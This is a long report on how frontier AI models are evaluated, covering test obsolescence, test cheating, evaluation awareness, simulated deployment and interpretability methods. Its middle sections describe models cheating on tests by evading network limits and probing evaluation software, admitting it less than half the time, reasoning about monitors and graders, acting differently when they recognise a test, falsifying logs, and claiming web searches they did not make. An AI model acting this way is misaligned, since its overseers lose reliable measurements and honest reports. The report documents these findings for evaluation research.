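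New models arrive faster than anyone can build such tests. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the lead on METR's chart passed from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.2, then Opus 4.6, then Mythos Preview. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, going by the launch date in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). At that pace, OpenAI would release two new flagship models in the five months that AISI needed for Zero Energy.

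Models may turn over even faster inside the companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR's tests take at least one or two weeks per model, and METR doesn't promise to cover every release. A safety framework that requires fresh results for each model therefore needs to have its tests ready before the model is finished.

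### How hard a new test has to be

Some arithmetic shows how far ahead the test builders have to aim. Suppose the best model today has a time horizon of H hours, and horizons double every T months. After t months the best horizon will be H × 2^(t/T). A test that takes B months to build and must stay useful for L months after that has to outlast the best model of B + L months from now. Its tasks must therefore be about

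2^((B + L)/T)

times longer than today's best horizon. If a test takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, and has to last a year, B + L is 17 months. The table applies the three doubling times to a starting horizon of 16 hours, counting 40 hours to a working week.

| Doubling time | Tasks must be longer by a factor of | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 | 86 hours, or about 2 working weeks |
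| 4 months | 19 | 300 hours, or nearly 8 working weeks |
| 89 days | 56 | 900 hours, or over 22 working weeks |

Rearranged, the formula also gives the lifetime of a planned test. If the test takes five months to build and its tasks are ten times as long as the best current horizon, it will last about 18 months after it is finished at the slowest rate, 8 at the middle rate and less than 5 at the fastest. If its tasks are only twice as long, it will last two months at the slowest rate and be out of date before it is finished at the other two.

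A month spent building the test raises the required task length by the same factor as a month spent using it. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, cutting the building time from five months to one halves the required task length. This is one reason people are interested in having AI systems help build tests.

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, and test builders have tended to predict too slow a pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, when Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts felt much too conservative. AISI kept raising its forecasts of cyber ability during 2026, and models still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI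 au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*.

The doubling time might also shrink if AI systems speed up AI research. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the doubling time fell from four months to two on the day the test was finished, its tasks would have to be about 150 times longer than today's horizon, instead of 19 times. This is only an illustration, because the index doesn't measure horizons and the finding concerns one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *METR Time Horizons*, however, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which had driven the recent gains,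 already used a large share of companies' computing power.

The starting horizon is also poorly known. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the lower end. At a four-month doubling time, that gap equals over fourteen months of progress, longer than the year the test in the example was supposed to last.

The formula also assumes a test stops being useful when the best model passes half of it. Such a test can still distinguish between models for a while, but a decision maker who needs evidence that a model can't do something may have to stop relying on it much earlier. The Last Ones stopped being evidence of inability when Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts.

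Horizons may grow at different rates in different fields. METR's chart mostly covers tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and models improve more slowly on messier work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents succeeded in October at 46% of real research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is far behind what METR's chart would suggest. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating the chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice.

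If Naam is right, a test made of realistic work would last longer than the formula implies. For cyberattacks, though, the faster rate may be the better guide. An attacker knows at once whether a password works, and developers can most easily train models on tasks with such quick feedback. Plans for a new biological weapon take longer to check and depend more on judgement, so tests of that ability may well stay useful longer.

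### Why long tasks are expensive

The table is discouraging partly because someone has to measure how long each task takes a person. METR gives its tasks to professionals with about five years' experience and averages the times of those who succeed. Suppose a test has 20 tasks and three people attempt each one. At $150 an hour, METR's assumed rate for skilled labour in a different study, timing 86-hour tasks would cost about $800,000. Timing 900-hour tasks would cost about $8 million, excluding the cost of designing them.

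Spending more money can't remove the delay, because METR's tasks are supposed to be coherent pieces of work that several people can't simply split up. A 900-hour task would occupy one person full-time for more than five months. At an 89-day doubling time, the best model's horizon would more than triple over those months. Hong and colleagues' trial with novices had a milder form of the same problem, because the paper appeared six months after the laboratory work ended.

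Test builders therefore rely on estimates. Cotra notes that the human times for METR's long tasks are more often guessed than measured, and Newsroom America describes the tasks METR added in November as "estimated" to take people far longer. Measured averages can also mislead, because METR leaves out failed attempts.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to see how much this matters. Counting the failures raised models' horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's trend looks more robust than its individual figures. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people took on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too. Witkin is more critical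 in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's human sample is so small and unrepresentative that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart.

Witkin's criticism seems too strong if the question is whether models are improving quickly, since Zero Energy and FrontierMath also show rapid improvement without using METR's human times. It has more force against a claim that a particular model is two months short of a threshold, because a factor of 2.3 amounts to nearly five months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

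### Making tests last longer

Existing tasks might stay useful for longer if tests required greater reliability. Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks only look exhausted because the chart uses a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. This is a fair point about whether an employer could rely on a model, but it helps less with misuse, because an attacker can often try again. A model that succeeds three times in ten will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time. Reliability matters more to an attacker if one failure would alert the defenders.

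Test builders can also replace a test's contents regularly. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A model may have met older flaws in its training data, so new ones make the test fairer as well as harder. But builders have to keep updating the test, and scores from one edition may not be comparable with those from the next.

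Another approach is to include tasks of very different difficulty from the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, in which models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top "elite" class. The same two models scored 0% and 100% on Zero Energy, so FrontierCyber gives a much better idea of the distance between them. Its designers' difficulty ratings were imperfect, however, as GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

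METR has also tried a measure with no top score, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It compares how much money a person and an AI agent must spend to achieve the same improvement in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.

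A contest like this can distinguish between models for as long as someone can still improve the record. METR still needed a human baseline, so it interviewed two contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each past improvement. METR calls the resulting figure very uncertain. The method also needs a goal that a computer can score safely and in small steps, so it suits research on training AI models far better than weapon-making.

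## Do test results predict how a model behaves in use?

The tests described so far measure ability. A decision maker also needs to know a model's tendencies, which Shevlane and colleagues wanted alignment evaluations to measure. For example, almost any model that can manage files could delete a company's records, but the company wants to know whether it would do so without permission.

Testers can learn little about a model's tendencies from its ability. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tests, and all five cheated. They looked up answers online, got around network restrictions or probed the evaluation software. The stronger models were no more likely to cheat than the weaker ones, and AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model matters more than its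 ability. Asking the models didn't help much, since they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

A tendency to cheat can also make a test of ability unreliable. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that failed every run on Zero Energy. METR (2026) reports that it caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. A time horizon depends on which runs count as successes, so METR had to decide how to count the runs in which Sol cheated.

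R&D World reports three estimates of Sol's 50% time horizon, which differ in how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures, which is METR's normal rule, gave 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

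The highest estimate of Sol's time horizon, 270 hours, is about four and a half doublings above the lowest, 11.3 hours. That gap equals about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. The highest makes its horizon more than twenty times as long as Opus 4.6's.

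Counting a cheating run as a failure understates a model's ability if the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs made the interval for Sol almost uselessly wide, because Sol had cheated on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model. METR would need tasks that are harder to cheat on, or a model that cheats less, because better statistics can't solve this problem.

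### Evaluation awareness and metagaming

METR could at least see Sol cheating. Testers would be worse off if a model recognised the test, behaved well for that reason, and then cheated in real use. Researchers had measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, well before Sol. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart. On transcripts of models working as agents, it scored 0.95, against 0.996 for two human reviewers. All the models guessed "test" too often.

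This awareness can grow during training without anyone aiming for it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen, of Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, studied OpenAI's model o3 during a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. They relied on o3's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3 wrote that it was facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

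Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game. A model metagames when it reasons about how it might be graded, rewarded or overseen, even though nothing in the scenario mentions this. In one task, a model was told not to use code for its calculations and reasoned that a monitor might notice if it did. A model can metagame in training, in tests or in use, and its guess about the grader may be wrong. Metagaming rose in both ability tests and alignment tests. It also rose in a scenario where the model's reasoning stayed the same length, so the increase wasn't simply a result of longer reasoning.

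OpenAI's later alignment training reduced metagaming substantially only in some scenarios. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a scenario where the model learned that a high score would block its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a third scenario, which tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had stopped metagaming in that scenario or had only stopped writing it down.

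Metagaming is harmless in itself, but it becomes a problem for a decision maker if a model behaves well only because it expects to be checked, since it may then behave badly when it doesn't. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The figures come from different models and count only what the models wrote out. Even so, models seem to think about graders far more often in tests than in use, which is a reason to doubt that the two settings are alike.

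### Warnings in a test and at work

A study OpenAI published on 3 November 2026 found that this difference made models look worse in tests than they are. The study, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), examined what agents do when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. It compared six models' results on a test of respecting warnings with how the models handled comparable situations in real use. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

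All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test attempts and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. The rates in real cases are much higher than those Schoen and Nitishinskaya found in ordinary use, perhaps because Hsu and Arnesen looked only at moments when an agent met a warning or something like it, and such moments resemble tests.

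Whether the model recognised the test seems to have mattered less than whether it guessed the test's purpose. Infobae reports that the model succeeded in 46.1% of attempts overall. It succeeded in 61.3% when it worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. The lower rate makes some sense, because a warning that appears mid-task can look like a planted instruction, and a model trying to resist those will ignore it.

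These percentages don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, because a clearly worded warning, for instance, might make a model more likely both to guess correctly and to comply. To test whether it did, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the right objective or a wrong one shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The models that most often wrote down a wrong objective also had the largest gaps between test and use.

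The experiment is good evidence that a model's idea of the objective affects its score. That idea may not explain the whole gap, because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and some of the test warnings may have been harder to get right. The study also covers only six models, all from one company.

### Why a pessimistic test is still a problem

A test that makes models look worse than they are can still fail to help a developer decide whether to release one. Suppose a developer will release an agent only if it respects at least 80% of warnings in real use, and the agent scores 50% in the test. If the gap between the test and real use is the smallest that Hsu and Arnesen found, the agent's real rate is about 60%, and the developer should hold it back. If the gap is the largest they found, the real rate is about 87%, and the developer can release it. The developer can't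 tell from the score which case applies.

A developer who has seen several false alarms may also dismiss the next bad score, even if it reflects a real problem. And if the developer trains the model until its score improves, the model may only get better at guessing what the test is for. Schoen and Nitishinskaya have a similar worry, that a model could get through alignment training by reasoning about what the graders want. That skill wouldn't help in real use, where there is usually no examiner's purpose to guess.

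A model can also behave better in a test than in use. The post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes putting Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The post calls the result very tentative because it came from a couple of days' work and one artificial environment. The result does fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, though, because the added line told the model both that it was in a test and what the test measured.

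Training probably affects whether a model behaves better or worse in tests than in use. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. When an ordinary user asked this model for help with a terrorist plot, it refused. The researchers could get it to do such things by adding a prompt saying it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. A model like this would behave worse in a test than in ordinary conversation, but it might also misbehave in use whenever a job resembled a graded task.

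The warnings test was still useful for comparing models. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) reports that models with better scores on it also tended to do better in real use. The test understated how well every model did, but it could rank them correctly if it understated them by similar amounts. The gap between test results and real use varied by up to 27 points across models, so the test could put two models with close scores in the wrong order, and six models are too few to show how often that would happen. A developer could reasonably use the test to notice that a new version is much worse than the last one, but using it to decide whether a model is good enough for release is riskier.

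Tests of how a model tends to behave also become less informative as models improve, even when no model gets a perfect score. OpenAI warns that a scenario that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next, because stronger models are better at spotting made-up data and inconsistent tool responses. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, and that more realistic tests help but are not enough. Some interpretability researchers instead try to suppress this recognition inside the model.

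### Simulating a release

Testers can also make a test realistic by building it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start with anonymised conversations between people and an earlier OpenAI model. They cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then measures how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool, and these rates are the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

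Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. For the newest, GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real figures. Among kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time, while a standard set of difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

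The simulation did less well when compared with the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation was more accurate on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. Many rates had hardly changed, so the assumption was often close. Where the rate had changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. Regulators care most about such changes, but can't know beforehand which rates will change.

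The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and tells the user that it searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment their worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Copying the environment is harder for agents, whose work depends on files and websites that keep changing. The main forecasts also left out Codex and business customers, and covered only one reply at a time, whereas an agent may work for hours.

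One advantage of the simulation is that it hardly looks like a test to the model. When researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it recognised standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Williams and colleagues found that rates of evaluation awareness in the simulated conversations were close to those in real use.

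### How many clean runs are enough?

Even a perfectly realistic test has trouble with rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent of each other. The chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn), so pn is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0. The upper bound is therefore

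p ≈ 3/n.

If one of AISI's five models had not cheated in any of its 475 runs, AISI could have concluded only that the model cheats less than about 0.6% of the time. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. Even that rate could be too high for a popular product, since ten million conversations a day would produce up to 100 failures daily.

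A model is likely to pass only if its true failure rate is well below the limit. If the rate is one in 200,000, which is half the limit, 300,000 runs would produce 1.5 failures on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. After one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so the developer would need roughly 470,000 runs in total. If the grader misses half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many runs.

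A clean test record is much weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test. Suppose a model recognises 99% of the test runs, as the model in The Decoder's account could, and never misbehaves in those. Only 3,000 of the 300,000 runs are then evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. A model that recognised every run could pass the test however badly it behaved in use. This is the worst case, because Hsu and Arnesen's experiment suggests that recognition alone often doesn't change a model's behaviour. But a developer can't rule it out by adding more runs of the same kind.

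Cost also limits how many tests a developer can run. Having a model write one reply to a recorded conversation is cheap, which is why Williams and colleagues could hope to detect new misbehaviour as rare as three cases in 100,000. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 300,000 runs would cost about $50 million, and the developer would have to repeat them for the next model.

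Testers can do far less testing if they concentrate on the situations where failures happen. If a model misbehaves only when it encounters a warning, and one in every thousand conversations contains one, then 300 clean runs with warnings are enough to put the failure rate in those situations below 1%, and so below one in 100,000 overall. This works only if testers know which situations are dangerous and how often they come up.

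### Tests built from incidents

One way to find the dangerous situations is to learn from real failures. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model that could work by itself for very long periods had misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) claims that improving the model's results on these tests also led to safer behaviour in real use.

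The claim is plausible, since a test copied from a real incident includes at least one realistic situation. But OpenAI published no figures to support it and made several other changes at about the same time, including training the model to remember instructions during long sessions and adding a monitor that could pause a session and alert the user. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new tests. The tests also cover only failures that somebody has already noticed, and OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

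Tests of this kind come too late to inform the decision to let staff use the model, but they can inform the decision to give it to more people. The approach relies on what Collingridge called corrigibility, so developers have to notice failures when they happen. AISI's researchers now think noticing failures is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

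## What can interpretability methods show about how a model works?

A tester who sees only what a model writes and does can't always tell whether it behaved well because it recognised the test. Interpretability researchers instead examine the numbers the model computes while producing its answer.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the activation, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the activation and adds them to it. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next.

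Researchers can copy the activation at any layer exactly, but interpreting it is difficult. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that his colleagues could make sense of a few single neurons, but that most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. His colleagues called this superposition. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, so researchers have to look for each concept as a pattern across the whole activation.

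### Linear probes

The cheapest way to find such a pattern is to look for one concept at a time. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents a request as dangerous. She labels a few thousand requests as dangerous or harmless, runs the model on them and records the activation h at one layer. She then trains a classifier, called a linear probe, on the recordings:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

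Training sets the weights w and the constant b. For an activation h, σ converts the sum w·h + b into a number from 0 to 1, which is the estimated probability p that the request is dangerous. If the activation had only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 1), with w = (0.5, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum would be 1.5 and p would be about 82%.

The researcher checks the probe on requests it was not trained on, preferably of a different kind, because the probe may have learned something irrelevant, such as that her dangerous examples were longer. Even a probe that passes shows only that the activation contains the information, which the model may not use. The probe also covers only the concept that the researcher thought to label.

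### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find concepts without naming them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the list of numbers. The network first computes how strongly each feature is present, f, and then rebuilds the activation from the features:

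f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the network for using many features or activating them strongly. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two terms.

A small example shows the effect of this trade-off. The activation is (3.1, 4.0), the dictionary has three features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and λ = 0.5.

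| Description of the activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 of A and 4.0 of B | 0 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 5 of C and 0.1 of A | 0 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 5.06 of C | 0.0064 | 2.53 | 2.54 |

The last description scores best by a small margin, although it is slightly wrong. If the model really had combined a strong concept C with a faint trace of concept A, the autoencoder would have left out the trace.

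After training, a person or another AI model labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. By 2024 Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. They included one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, these features covered at most about 3% of them. Researchers can measure how well the features rebuild an activation, but a low error doesn't show that the labels are right or that the model computes with these features.

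### Steering

To test a label, researchers change the feature and see what the model does. They can steer the model by adding the feature's direction d to the activation with some strength α, or remove ("ablate") the feature by subtracting however much of it is present:

steering: h → h + αd

ablation: h → h − (h · d)d

The ablation formula assumes that d has length 1, as C does. Ablating C in the example would leave (0.064, −0.048), which is nearly zero. Anthropic's best-known demonstration was Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model in which researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its responses mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

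A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so researchers compare a push along the labelled direction with random pushes of the same size. If only the labelled direction has the predicted effect, that is good evidence that it can influence the output, but not that the feature caused the original answer. Ablation, which removes the feature, tests this more directly, though an answer that survives ablation may have had a second cause. Neither test shows how the feature became active or what happened between it and the answer.

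### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph diagrams the steps a model took from a single prompt to the next token, showing which features were active and how much each one influenced the others. When one of Anthropic's models was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin".

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain how to build such a graph in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the parts of the model that do calculations at each token, then swap it in for those parts. The resulting "replacement model" is easier to read but only a rough copy. For a small 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time, on a test that left out tokens the original predicted easily.

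To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy. They add back the transcoder's error at every point and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The influences on a feature then simply add up. If a source feature s has activity a_s and is connected to a target t with weight w_st, its influence is

A_st = a_s × w_st

and the total input to t is the sum of all such influences. A "Dallas" feature with activity 4 and a weight of 0.5 would contribute 2 to "Texas". Another feature with activity 1 and a weight of −0.5 would take away 0.5, leaving 1.5. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so an algorithm prunes the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.

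The corrected copy always gives the same output as the original model because the researchers have added the errors back, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. To test the graph, researchers change a feature in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that the changes generally matched the predictions, with some deviations.

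By design, the graphs' error terms have no inputs, so whatever the model computed there remains unexplained. The attention patterns are also frozen, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph showed a path from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to its initial. "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the word acting mainly through attention.

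Many graphs are also too tangled to help. According to notes on *Circuit Tracing* in Knowledge Atlas, an online collection, the method gave a satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts. That may be enough for a scientist exploring how models work, who can move on to another prompt, but a developer who needs to explain a specific conversation in which a model did something alarming can't do that. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended Anthropic's method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inside of models.

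### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method whose output is much easier to read. For any activation, the Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of words that the activation disposes the model to produce, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute a matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

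The matrix records how much a small change in each number at layer ℓ changes each number at the last layer, averaged over a thousand prompts and over the current and later tokens. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and treat the result as if it had come from the last layer:

scores = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts picks out concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words. An older method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which applies the new method to a different type of model, also stresses that the Jacobian lens is derived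 from the model's own mathematics rather than trained to predict its output.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each substitute at random from the same category. The model gave the answer that fit the substitute in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

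Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the direction for "spider" already contains some "8", in which case swapping the animals would merely replace one answer with another. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model worked out the animal first and used it to find the number.

The researchers call the part of an activation that these word directions can describe the J-space. It behaves somewhat like the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain, a small shared store from which many separate processes can read. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. Removing the strongest contents of the J-space reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions to near zero in the harshest version, but barely changed its scores on multiple-choice knowledge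 questions and on judging a text's sentiment.

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in activations, but variation is a poor guide to importance. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built ordinary probes for the unspoken middle step and split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part carried only about 10–15% of the probe's variation, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space. Most of what a probe picks up may therefore have little effect on the answer.

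The model can also use information without going through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers warn that misbehaviour that is practised enough might bypass the J-space in the same way.

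The lens can also identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it doesn't show how the concepts on its list relate to one another. In roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly noise, and even in the middle layers some lists make no sense to the researchers. But the method is simple enough for outsiders to try. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on a site for sharing AI models, reproduces a small example on an open model.

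### Turning activations into text

A list of words can't express a complete thought, such as a suspicion that the user is really a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model to turn activations into prose. The first, the verbalizer V, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. They train the pair together to minimise

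L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

and report the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus L divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. As the J-space results show, the missing 20–40% could still matter a great deal.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be processing as it read each text. Without this step, some early runs degenerated into gibberish even while reconstruction improved. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction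 score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

Researchers tested cause and effect by editing the verbalizer's description of Claude Opus 4.6 as the model was about to finish a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. The model often ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" instead, but steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd.

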